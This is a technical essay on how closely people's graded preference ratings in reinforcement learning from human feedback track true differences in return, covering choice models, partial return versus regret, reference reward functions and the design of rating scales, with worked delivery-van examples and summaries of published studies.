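# How well people's preference ratings track true differences in return

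## Preference ratings, returns and what calibration means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system when nobody can write a formula for what it should do. People judge examples of the system's behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their judgments, and a learning algorithm trains the system to maximize that reward. Usually people judge which of two behaviours is better. In some designs, they also give a number for how much better it is, called a graded preference rating. Whether researchers can treat this number as a quantity depends on the rater's calibration, which is how closely the ratings follow the true differences between the behaviours.

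### From comparisons to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of states, takes an action in each, and receives a numerical reward after each step. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Usually an engineer writes the reward function. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that an agent learning from human feedback has no such function and can only query a person, most often about a pair of segments. A segment is a stretch of behaviour, such as a short video, and its partial return is the sum of the rewards within it.

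*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that later work mostly follows. The researchers trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers dropped the pairs that couldn't be compared. While the agent acted to earn the currently estimated reward, a program sent pairs of clips of its behavior to raters, and a neural network adjusted the reward estimate to fit all the comparisons so far.

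Fitting requires an assumption about how returns produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β ΔG))

Here ΔG is the return of the first segment minus that of the second, and β, the rationality coefficient, sets how sharply choices respond to it. Suppose a delivery vehicle gains 10 points for each parcel it delivers, loses 1 for each pothole it hits and loses 50 for hitting a pedestrian. In segment 1 it delivers a parcel and hits one pothole, a return of 9. In segment 2 it hits one pothole and delivers nothing, a return of −1. So ΔG is 10. With β at 0.1 the model gives a 73% chance that the rater picks segment 1; with β at 0.5 the chance is above 99%. If ΔG were zero the chance would be one half whatever the value of β. (The formula takes raters to be judging partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022),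 in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people respond more to regret, the distance between the decisions in a segment and the best available ones.)

The network does not know the true returns. It puts its own estimates into the formula, and training adjusts those estimates to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

−[μ₁ log P(1 preferred to 2) + μ₂ log P(2 preferred to 1)]

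with μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0 if the rater picked segment 1, the reverse for segment 2, and one half each for a tie. If the rater picks segment 1 and the network had given that choice a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31. Had the network given it 27%, the loss would be 1.31. Summed over all pairs, the smallest loss belongs to the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people slip at a roughly constant rate however large the difference.

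Choices don't determine the unit of reward, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Knox and colleagues mostly omit β for this reason. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, state that when noise varies from one question to the next, choice probabilities determine the reward gap only relative to the noise. Most datasets hold a single answer for each pair, so the probabilities can't be observed directly. A reward model trained on choices alone still learns something about the size of reward differences. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, found this in simulations where they knew the true values. They attribute it partly to the smoothness of neural networks, which give similar rewards to similar items, and describe what a model learns this way as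 indirect and often weak.

### What a graded rating adds

Two more pairs can be compared with the parcel pair. In one, both segments show a delivery and the second also shows a pothole, so ΔG is 1. In the other, the segments are alike except that the vehicle hits a pedestrian in the second, so ΔG is 50. A competent rater asked for a plain choice answers "the first" for all three pairs, so the labels are identical. If the rater instead uses a slider from −10 (the second is far better) to +10 (the first is far better), on which one point stands for two points of return, the answers are +5 for the parcel pair, +0.5 for the pothole pair and +10, the slider's maximum, for the pedestrian pair.

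Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, built this into a model of the rater. Their slider runs from −1 to 1. The rating is proportional to the difference in reward until that difference reaches some fraction of the largest possible one, and beyond that saturation point the rating stays at the end of the scale. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, which in the example would be parcels, potholes and pedestrians. The learner can infer an inequality from a choice, such as that the weight on parcels is above zero, and an equation from a rating short of the end of the scale. The +5 and the +0.5 imply that a parcel matters ten times as much as a pothole, even if the learner doesn't know how many points of return one point on the slider stands for. For a noise-free rater who fits the model, Wilde and colleagues prove that the worst-case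 error after a set of ratings is never larger than after choices on the same pairs.

The proof assumes proportionality. A rater who answered +6 for the parcel and +2 for the pothole would have the direction of both preferences right, and the learner would infer that a parcel is worth three potholes.

Designers also disagree about what a graded label means. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of language models have used labels running from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". One group used the label as a margin by which the better answer's reward should exceed the other's, another as a weight on the loss, and a third as the probability that the preference is correct, with values such as 0.65 for the weakest label and 0.95 for the strongest. A label used as a margin represents the size of the difference between the answers,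 while one used as a probability represents confidence in the preference, or perhaps how many people would agree with it.

### Size, confidence and agreement

The pothole pair shows how the size of a difference, the rater's confidence and the share of people who would agree can diverge. One segment is better by only one point out of a possible fifty or more, but the rater has no doubt which it is, and nearly everyone who watched would agree. A rating of size should therefore be close to zero, while a rating of confidence or agreement should be close to the end of the scale. In Stanford ILIAD's *Drink Delivery Experiment*, in which people taught a robot how to bring a customer a drink, the researchers told participants that the slider is "NOT a measure of uncertainty". They gave the example of two trajectories that differ only in that one is slightly faster. A person could be very confident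 which is better and should still move the slider only a little. A rater can also be unsure whether there is any difference when it may be enormous, as when a parked van hides whether the vehicle struck the pedestrian.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot account for the pothole pair. With β at 0.5, it predicts that 62% of answers will favour the smoother ride. Predicting 99% requires a β of about 4.6, but at that value the predicted choices for the parcel and the pedestrian are both so close to certain that no realistic number of answers could tell them apart. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same objection using chatbot answers. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice would each win nearly every comparison, so a model that estimates size from choice frequency treats them as equally important. The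 model does better where people choose inconsistently because the difference is small and hard to see, since choice frequency then does increase with the size of the difference.

The level of agreement in a group also doesn't show how confident its members are. *Evaluating Artificial Systems for Pairwise Ranking Tasks Sensitive to Individual Differences* (2019) notes that a group can split over a pair of images because people confidently choose different ones or because they hesitate and their answers fluctuate. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) formalizes this by giving each annotator a personal probability of preferring one option and defining the population's preference as the average of these probabilities. An average of 70% could therefore come from a group in which each person chooses that option 70% of the time, or from one in which seven in ten people always choose it and the other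 three never do, and in neither case does it measure ΔG.

Real ratings seem to mix all this together. In *Emotion Ratings*, Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021) asked three raters whether each of 700 sentences expressed an emotion, how strong it was and how confident they were. On the 304 sentences that all three called emotional, strength and confidence correlated at between 0.50 and 0.64, depending on the rater. Some sentences were rated weakly emotional with full confidence, but none were rated strongly emotional with the lowest confidence. Those raters judged single items, whereas Khorasani and colleagues audited graded comparisons in HelpSteer3, a public collection of chatbot answers that people compared on a scale from −3 to +3. They set aside one annotator's rating, took the pairs on which the rest agreed in direction, and checked whether that annotator agreed too. The annotator did so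 96.35% of the time when the others' ratings were weak, and every time when they were stronger, so the strength of a rating predicts agreement. Khorasani and colleagues add that their result establishes neither equal spacing between the steps nor calibrated confidence, and that it cannot distinguish a larger gap in reward from a larger gap relative to noise.

Weak ratings are also less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated five-point comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. The "slightly better" ratings were inconsistent enough that the researchers set them aside for testing. A low rating in such data may record either a small difference the person saw clearly or a guess. The middle of the scale is similarly ambiguous, since Afsharrad and colleagues define zero to cover both "about equal" and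 "not sure". Christiano and colleagues had avoided this by giving raters a separate button for pairs they could not compare.

### Four strengths of calibration

From here on, a rating means a rater's report of the size of a return difference, and the question is how accurate that report is. Each rater has a response function, which gives their average rating for any return difference. Calibration can then hold at four strengths, each of which implies the weaker ones.

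The weakest form of calibration is right direction, where the rating is positive when the true difference in return, ΔG, is positive and negative when it is negative. The next is right order of sizes, where a larger difference always gets a rating that is larger in size, whichever segment is better. The third is proportional sizes, where the average rating equals k × ΔG for some positive number k, so double the difference gets double the rating and no difference gets zero. A rater who favours whichever segment comes first fails this even if their average rating rises linearly with ΔG. The strongest is equal sizes on a common scale, where k has the same agreed value for every rater, so a +5 stands for the same difference in return whoever gives it.

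Four imaginary raters, who all see the same four pairs, illustrate the steps. The agreed scale is again one rating point for every two points of return.

| Rater | ΔG = 2 | ΔG = 4 | ΔG = 10 | ΔG = 20 | Strength reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +6 | +3 | +9 | +4 | right direction |
| Ben | +5 | +6 | +8 | +9 | right order of sizes |
| Chloe | +0.5 | +1 | +2.5 | +5 | proportional sizes |
| Dev | +1 | +2 | +5 | +10 | equal sizes on the common scale |

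Doubling Chloe's ratings gives Dev's. No single multiplier converts Ben's ratings into Dev's, although some curve would. A scale with endpoints also limits calibration, because even Dev must give the same +10 to every pair past the saturation point. A claim of calibration therefore holds over a stated range of differences. It also applies to average ratings, so a calibrated rater's individual answers may still vary widely.

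How much a project must assume about its ratings depends on how it uses them. Afsharrad and colleagues treat the labels as ordered categories and learn the thresholds in reward difference that separate them during training, so they need the ratings to do little more than rank the differences by size. Fixed margins of 3, 2 and 1 assume equal steps between labels. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that ordinary rating scales have equal steps, since a 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully a fifth as good as a 5. They instead ask people how much they would pay for the better answer, then divide each person's figures by that person's standard deviation to put everyone on one scale. This works if the raters saw comparable pairs and had similar spreads of true preference. Otherwise, the division removes real differences in preference along with differences in how people use numbers.

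Two other properties have similar names. The first is agreement between raters, which can be measured without a reference return. Two people who answer +9 to everything agree perfectly but are badly calibrated. Chloe and Dev never give the same number, yet both have the proportions right. The second is the calibration of a reward model's predicted probabilities. Among the pairs where the model gives the first option a 70% chance, for example, people should choose that option about 70% of the time. A model can pass this test by predicting 99% for both the spelling mistake and the medical advice, without containing any information about which matters more.

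### Why the order is not enough

An agent choosing the better of two known outcomes needs only their order, but one that adds up rewards over time, or acts without knowing what will follow, also needs their sizes. Knowing that parcels are good and potholes are bad does not settle whether to take a road with one parcel and eight potholes. Sizes matter even more under risk, as Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate in *ResponseRank* with a choice between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good and occasionally catastrophic. Suppose a safe route returns 6, and a shortcut returns 10 nine times in ten and −50 the tenth time. The shortcut averages 4, so the safe route is better. If the catastrophe were recorded as −10, the shortcut would average 8 and appear better, although the order of the three outcomes would be the same. Whitfill and Slocum prove a general result of this kind for language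 models. No algorithm given only labels for which of two answers to a prompt is better can always find the model its developer would prefer, because those labels do not show how to trade a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. Comparing pairs of segments is less restrictive, since one segment can contain several events. A rater who accepts eight potholes for a parcel but refuses twelve has shown that the parcel makes up for somewhere between eight and twelve potholes. Learning trade-offs this way takes many well-chosen pairs, whereas a calibrated rating could supply the same information in one or two answers.

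## Choosing the true return to compare ratings with

To compare ratings with true differences in return, researchers must first decide whose reward function counts as true. They can teach participants a reward function and test them on it, or describe a task in words, such as opening a window, and use the reward that engineers wrote for the simulator. They can also let people judge by their own taste, as most training projects do, but then no reference return exists. The choice determines what a poor score means. Participants who rate badly after learning the rewards may have trouble with the arithmetic or the slider, while those who only heard the task described may disagree with the engineers.

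### Teaching participants a reward function

Teaching participants a task's rewards lets researchers calculate an exact return for every segment, by a standard the participants have seen. Knox and colleagues did this with a delivery game. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, and taught them to drive a van on a 10-by-10 grid. A move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin in the cell adds $1 and a roadblock takes $1 away. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and either ends the episode. Driving into a house leaves the van where it was but still uses fuel.

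The instructions avoided the words "reward" and "return" and told participants to maximize the van's profit. Between instructions, participants drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and then drove two episodes on the test map. Next, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments, most of them three moves long, and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell", without saying how much better one segment was.

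Knox and colleagues kept only 50 of their 143 participants in the analysis. They removed 58 who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the rules, a threshold they chose after seeing the spread of scores. They removed another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs. A quiz is a reasonable way to check that the teaching worked. The sheep rule is riskier for measuring calibration because it uses people's answers to remove those who made the worst mistakes, so the remaining participants will look better than the people a project would actually recruit. This probably matters less for comparing models of preference, which was the purpose of the study.

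The main objection to teaching participants the reward is that it tests how well they apply somebody else's reward values a few minutes after learning them. Raters in a real project have to express their own wants, or a company's, which nobody has written down as reward values, so good results in the delivery game might not carry over. Knowing the reward values also isn't enough for a participant to judge how good a position is. Knox and colleagues deliberately designed a map on which bad driving is easy to spot but the best route from most cells is hard to find.

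### Partial return, change in expected return and regret

Even with an agreed reward function, researchers can calculate the worth of a segment in several ways. Partial return counts only the rewards inside the segment. The alternatives also use the value of a state, V, which is the highest return an agent can expect from that state onwards.

- Change in expected return = partial return + V(end state) − V(start state)
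- Regret = the sum, over the actions in the segment, of V(state) − Q(state, action)

Q is the expected return from taking an action and acting as well as possible afterwards, so each term in the regret is the expected return lost through one decision. A segment has zero regret if every decision in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise.

When each action has only one possible outcome, as in the delivery game, regret is the change in expected return with its sign reversed. The two can differ in size when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $100. In a segment where someone buys a ticket and wins, the partial return and the change in expected return are both +99. The regret is 0.90 whether or not the ticket wins, because buying one loses $0.90 on average. People who judge segments by their outcomes will therefore like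 this one much more than people who judge the decisions.

Partial return and regret can disagree even when chance plays no part. Suppose two vans start on ordinary road, six moves from the destination. The last move earns $50 and each move before it costs $1, so the starting position is worth 45. In segment 1, the van drives three cells straight towards the destination and ends three moves away, in a position worth 48. In segment 2, the van drives two cells away from the destination and then bumps into a house, ending eight moves away in a position worth 43. Both segments cost $3, so both have a partial return of −3. But segment 1 has a regret of 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0, and segment 2 has a regret of 45 − (−3 + 43) = 5.

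Suppose a rater gives this pair +5 on a slider where one point stands for one dollar. The difference in partial return is 0, so by that measure the rater has reported a preference where there should be none. The rating exactly matches the difference in regret, which is 5.

Knox and colleagues found that people's choices depend on where segments start and end. They grouped pairs of segments by their difference in partial return. Within a group, a person who attended only to partial return would have no reason to favour segments that improved the van's position. In the two groups with enough data to test, where the difference was −1 or −2, the rank correlation between choices and the change in the value of the position was about 0.3 (p < 0.0001).

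Regret also predicted the whole set of choices better than partial return did. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The size of the gap between the two models depends on which pairs people compared, since the researchers deliberately included many on which the models predict opposite answers.

They then fitted a model with a separate weight for each component, which brought the loss down to 0.55. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the weight on the value of the end state was 0.94 and the weight on the value of the start state was −0.53. Those two weights would be 1 and −1 if participants judged by regret, and both 0 if they judged by partial return. So participants counted the value of the end state almost in full but corrected for the value of the start state only about half as much as regret requires.

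The half-correction matters when segments start in different places. Suppose two vans drive perfectly for three moves, one going from a cell worth 45 to a cell worth 48 and the other from 35 to 38. Their partial returns are equal and both regrets are zero. Under the fitted weights, the first van still scores higher by 10 × 0.94 − 10 × 0.53 = 4.1. A rater who followed these weights would look biased whether judged by partial return or by regret. But the weights describe a group making plain choices, and individual raters using a slider could differ.

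A project also has to decide which standard it wants its raters to follow. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited supply of choices made by regret identifies the best policies, while the same supply made by partial return may not. One reason is that noise-free choices by partial return reveal only the order of the outcomes, which is not enough to determine whether a risky shortcut is better than a safe route.

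Proportional graded ratings would solve this problem, but not another that Knox and colleagues describe. Adding a constant to the reward for every step adds the same amount to any two segments of equal length, so the difference in their partial returns stays the same. But if each move earned a dollar instead of costing one, the best policy would be to drive around forever without delivering anything. Even a rater perfectly calibrated to partial return would give the same ratings whether moves earned or cost a dollar.

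The standards agree when both segments are whole episodes with the same start and nothing is random. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates labels by comparing the summed reward of whole trajectories, on the grounds that labelling short segments this way does not match human judgments. However, a preference between two long episodes gives little information about which moments made one better.

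### What the rater expects to happen next

Regret assumes that the rater knows how valuable each position is, but in practice the rater is guessing and may be wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes that people judge a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is its partial return plus the rater's estimate of the return that will follow. In the paper's example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid and loses a little reward with each step. Segment A has a partial return of −1 and segment B has −2. A rater who thinks that moving left leads to a dead end prefers B, while one who thinks that a robot leaving the left side reappears on the right prefers A. Both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly and disagree only about how the grid works.

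This changes how we judge a rater. Suppose that in the van example a rater wrongly believes there is a shortcut from the second van's final cell, and so values that position at 47 instead of its true 43. The rater expects a difference of 1 and answers +1, which is four points too low compared with regret but exactly matches the rater's own expectations. Explaining the map would correct the rater's mistake, while multiplying all this person's ratings by five would introduce new errors. A rater with the same false belief who answered +5 would be exaggerating the difference they expected, but would get a perfect score when compared with regret.

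Support for this model comes from theory and simulation. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid, one of whom believed the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side. Their algorithm learned both the reward and each rater's expectations, and recovered the shared reward from either rater's choices. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Because the simulated raters were programmed to follow the model, the result shows what a learner could recover if people judged this way, but doesn't test whether they do.

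Other researchers agree that raters look ahead but disagree about how. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts Marklund and Van Roy's model. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people imagine how an unfinished segment is likely to end, and that their preference may reverse if they expect a bad ending. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret, partly because raters may not know the environment as well as the regret model requires.

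What happens after a segment also depends on the agent's skill. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's beliefs about that skill affect their preferences. They showed one group a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying the law and overtaking safely, a second group a video of the car drifting between lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips on a graded scale. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove cautiously and the other drove faster, in a way that could end badly if it made a mistake.

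Participants who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these groups, the person who saw the crash had the more cautious average 31 percentage points more often than the other person did. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The researchers recruited 259 people, kept 146 after attention checks and other filters, and trimmed the groups to 46 each. They analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence.

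The study collected graded comparisons, which are rare in this literature, but it had no reference return, so it did not measure calibration. It does show that people can rate the same clips differently because of something outside the clips. The instructions may have encouraged this by presenting the answers as a way to improve the car. The researchers chose that wording so that participants would think about how a learning car might behave.

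Dandekar and colleagues argue that a rater's ideal belief about what happens after a segment ends is one that leads to the best policy the agent can learn from the comparisons. This is not always a belief in perfect driving. They tested the theory with simulated raters and an agent that sometimes moved at random near a cliff. When the agent never moved at random, labels from a rater who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.49 or less from raters who expected random moves. With the setting for random moves at 0.5, the correct belief produced −7.36 and a belief in perfect control produced −8.45. At 0.1, however, the correct belief produced a lower return than a belief in perfect control, 1.47 compared with 3.11.

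Skill can even reverse the sign of the reference. Suppose the short route from the first van's final cell passes a sheep, which this van would hit one time in ten, while the second van's longer route avoids it. The first position is then worth about 0.9 × 48 − 0.1 × 50, or 38, and segment 2 becomes the better one. The same pair of segments now has four different "true" differences:

| Reference | Value of position after segment 1 | Value of position after segment 2 | True difference |
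|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | – | – | 0 |
| Regret, assuming perfect driving | 48 | 43 | 5 |
| Expectation of a rater who believes in the shortcut | 48 | 47 | 1 |
| Expected return given the van's actual skill | about 38 | 43 | about −5 |

### Using the simulator's own reward

Robot simulators usually come with a reward function for each task. Using it as the reference means raters don't have to be taught anything, and their job is more like real labelling work. Several researchers have checked crowd labels against such rewards. But engineers write these functions to help a learning algorithm make progress, and the sizes of the rewards may not match anything a person would see in a video.

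The Window-open task in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, is an example. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) gives its reward formula. The reward at each step has a maximum of 10 and combines how close the window's handle is to its target with how close the robot's hand is to the handle. If the hand is already on the handle, the reward is 1 when the handle is outside a small zone around the target by the whole of its original distance from the target, about 3.1 when it is outside by half that distance, and 10 once it is inside the zone. The second half of this movement therefore raises the reward by more than three times as much as the first half. A rater who thinks a half-open window is half the job would get a poor calibration score without having clearly done anything wrong.

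Two reasonable reward functions for the same task can also disagree about how much better one behavior is than another. Cao and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5 the code for a simulated walking robot, without the official reward, and asked for a reward that would make the robot walk. Both rewards use forward speed, upright posture and height. The official reward multiplies a posture score by a speed score, so a robot that stands still earns a sixth of the maximum. GPT-5's reward adds the parts together, and the same robot earns half. A rating of how much better walking is than standing could match at most one of these rewards, and the instruction "walk normally" doesn't specify which.

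The same paper includes a small human study on the Window-open task, testing a training method that starts from a rough reward and learns corrections from preferences. Five volunteers read a description of the task, practised briefly and then chose the better animation in each pair, with a budget of 400 comparisons. The total reward appeared above each animation as a "soft reference" for unclear cases, and the researchers asked volunteers to avoid ties. In the paper's example comparisons, most volunteers preferred the segment with the lower return. Cao and colleagues explain that a segment can score well and still look clumsy or indirect to a person.

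The volunteers' choices show that people sometimes prefer the behavior with the lower engineered return, even when the returns are on the screen. The examples were included to illustrate a disagreement, so they can't show how often it happens, and five volunteers would be too few for a general estimate anyway. The volunteers only chose a side, so the study has no evidence about the size of ratings. Their choices could also reflect a mistake, a flaw in the reward, or a sensible guess about what the robot would do next, and the study can't distinguish these explanations. Agreement with the returns would have been weak evidence of good judgment, because the volunteers could have read the answer off the screen.

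### Letting people follow their own taste

The strongest reason to let raters use their own standards is that a preference-trained system is often supposed to learn those standards. Teaching raters a reward replaces their standards with the researcher's. But if two people using their own standards disagree about whether a fast, jerky movement is better than a slow, smooth one, no true return determines who is right, so calibration in the sense used here is undefined.

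Researchers can still check whether a person's ratings contradict each other. If someone rates A three points better than B, and B two points better than C, they should rate A five points better than C. Ratings that consistently pass this test behave like differences on some scale, but that scale could be smoothness when the project needs safety. A reward function fitted to the person's choices can't simply be treated as the true return either, because the sizes of its reward differences depend on the assumptions of the choice model.

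### A rule for choosing and reporting the reference

Ratings should be compared with a return that participants could work out and were asked to judge. To test whether people can turn a known difference in return into a number, researchers therefore need to teach them a reward function. An engineered reward suits the narrower question of whether people who hear a certain task description will reproduce that reward. Ratings based on personal taste can support claims about consistency but not accuracy.

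Researchers should also name the formula before they collect ratings, since afterwards they could pick whichever one makes the raters look best. For short segments, the evidence from Knox and colleagues favours regret as the main reference, with partial return reported beside it. If the task involves chance, researchers need to tell raters whether to judge the decision or the outcome, and should use regret as the reference for decisions and change in expected return for outcomes. Raters may need practice to follow such an instruction, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that train people towards a chosen standard.

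Some pairs should share a start state and an end state. When each action has only one possible outcome, partial return and regret give the same difference on these pairs, and the rater's guess about the future cancels out. A bad rating on such a pair is much more likely to be an error of judgment. On the other pairs, asking participants what they expect to happen next would help distinguish false beliefs from poor use of the scale.

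Researchers publishing a result should then state the reward function, how participants learned it, the formula, and what the formula assumes will happen after each segment. They should also say whether participants could see the returns, and give the results both before and after exclusions. If a rater looks accurate by regret and inaccurate by partial return, they should report both figures, because together they show which quantity the rater was following.

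## Designing the rating question and the set of pairs

After choosing a reference return, researchers must decide how raters will answer and which pairs of segments to show them. Both decisions can change how well calibrated a rater appears. A slider with too small a range can make a rater seem unable to distinguish large differences, and an easy set of pairs can make a careless rater look accurate. Most research on answer formats concerns plain choices or ratings of single items, so it applies to graded comparisons only by analogy.

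### Rating the difference or subtracting two ratings

Researchers can ask raters directly how much better one segment is than another, using a slider or labelled categories such as "slightly better". Or they can ask for a separate score for each segment and subtract one from the other. Separate scores require fewer ratings, since ten scored segments yield 45 differences, and subtracting cancels out the bias of a rater who adds a point to every score. But the errors in the two scores combine, so if they are independent and equally large, the difference has about 1.4 times the error of a single score. Rounding can also hide small differences. On a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 5, two segments that a rater values at 2.6 and 3.4 both get a 3.

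This happens often in language-model data. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored two chatbot answers from 1 to 5, then rated one of them "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated with the comparisons at 0.90, but when the two scores were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. The correlation may overstate how well the two formats agree, because annotators compared the answers just after scoring them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that scores and direct choices conflicted for about 60% of the data. Scores implied a tie 40.8% of the time, compared with 30.9% for direct choices.

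Comparing seems to produce somewhat more consistent answers than scoring, but the advantage varies:

- Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways. On a measure that runs from 0 to 1, agreement between experts was 0.80 for rankings built from choices and 0.70 for rankings built from scores.
- Wolfert, Kucherenko and colleagues (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, showed 130 people short clips of gesturing avatars. Choices were slightly faster and more reliable, and both methods ranked the clips similarly.
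- Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu (2026), in *Rating or comparing?*, showed 36 people 58 videos of falling objects and found similar reliability for the two methods.
- Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, repeated some translations to see whether people agreed with themselves. Self-agreement was 0.51 for choices and 0.40 for scores, a gap that could be chance (p = 0.16).

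None of these studies included a question about how much better one item was, so they don't show whether graded comparisons are accurate. But they do suggest that choices alone give weak information about the size of a difference. Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to convert the experts' choices into scores. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.28 points on the 1-to-5 scale, and by only 0.16 once both methods used the paintings with the most agreed-upon scores as fixed points.

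A study of graded preference ratings should ask raters for graded comparisons, since making them is the skill it measures. Asking raters to also score a few of the same segments individually would help show whether their errors come from the comparison format.

### Categories, sliders and the number of steps

Labelled categories are quick to use but, as noted earlier, the steps between them may not be equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, prove that even with equal steps, rounding can make the worse system score higher. Suppose a rater rounds up to the next whole number. System X always writes text worth 2.1, while system Y writes text worth 2 half the time and 3 the other half. Y's text is worth more on average (2.5 against 2.1), but X gets the higher average score (3 against 2.5).

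Labelled categories can test whether ratings have the right direction and order, but they are a poor test of whether ratings are proportional to the true differences in return. A rater who seems to exaggerate small differences may perceive them correctly but take "slightly better" to cover a wide range. Converting the categories to slider positions doesn't solve this. *Slider versus Likert scales* describes earlier work in which the step from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale did not match the distance from 0 to 20 on a 100-point slider.

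Psychologists disagree about how many steps a scale needs. *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019) found that personality questionnaires were less precise with two to five options, and that nothing improved beyond six, even with a continuous line. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, gave 3,434 students a career-interest questionnaire in ten formats. The gains slowed after seven or eight options, but the 101-point and continuous scales were the most reliable. Both studies measured reliability, which doesn't show whether ratings are accurate. Coarse steps also limit calibration because they hide small differences. If seven equally spaced positions cover differences from −20 to +20 points of return, they are 6.7 points apart, and even a perfect rater must answer zero for any difference smaller than 3.3 points.

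Angelike and Reips (2026), in *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales*, asked 222 people to mark given percentages, some by clicking on an empty line and others by dragging a marker already on it. Clicking produced smaller errors, which also varied less within and between people. If the marker starts in the centre of a comparison scale, where the centre means "no difference", researchers can't distinguish a tie from a skipped question. The slider in Stanford ILIAD's drink-delivery experiment has this weakness, since indifferent participants could leave it where it was. An empty line avoids this problem because even a tie requires a click.

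Marking percentages on a line would also be a good warm-up for raters. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2022), in *Accuracy and precision of responses to visual analog scales*, found that people differ in how accurately and consistently they place such marks. If a rater regularly marks 75% when asked to mark 70%, researchers can separate that error from mistakes about return.

### Wording, ties and "can't tell"

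The Stanford ILIAD researchers asked participants "how much you like one trajectory relative to the other?" and warned them not to use the slider to show certainty. Before starting, participants also had to correctly answer a two-question quiz, which is worth copying because it checked whether they knew what a large slider movement means. The word "like" suits a study of personal taste, but participants who have learned a reward function need a question about that reward, such as "How many dollars better did the left van do, counting where each van ended up?" The last clause makes the rating cover more than partial return, so researchers would drop it if partial return were their reference.

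The ends of the scale need equally definite labels. In a robot study, *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), ten participants compared clips on a scale from −100 to 100 whose ends meant a "strong preference". They were to consider whether the robot's behaviour was reasonable, whether its movement was stable, safe and repeatable, and whether the clip would make good training data. This scale was adequate for finding which of two methods people preferred, but a rating of 60 on it has no definite meaning, and a "strong" preference could mean that the rater was very confident rather than that one clip was much better. A label such as "$20 better or more" leaves less room for interpretation. A second question about how sure the rater is would let people express doubt separately.

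Opinions differ on whether to allow ties. Wang and colleagues left them out to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look for small differences. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model, describes a five-option scale with a tie in the middle. Its developers found that counting the strength of preferences did not change how models ranked, but that offering the stronger and weaker options made annotators more confident in their answers. A calibration study needs a tie option because it should include some pairs with no difference in return, for which a tie is the only correct answer.

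"Can't tell" should be a separate button, as in the study by Christiano and colleagues. Researchers should report how often each rater uses it at each size of difference in return, because a rater who skips all the hard pairs will look more accurate on the rest.

### Anchors and practice pairs

An anchor is an example with a stated rating, such as a pair of segments labelled "this is a +10". Without anchors, two raters can use the same scale differently. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of one rater who scores everything between 0 and 10 and another who stays between 90 and 100. They show that averaging scores across raters requires everyone to agree on the best and worst outcomes and give them the same numbers.

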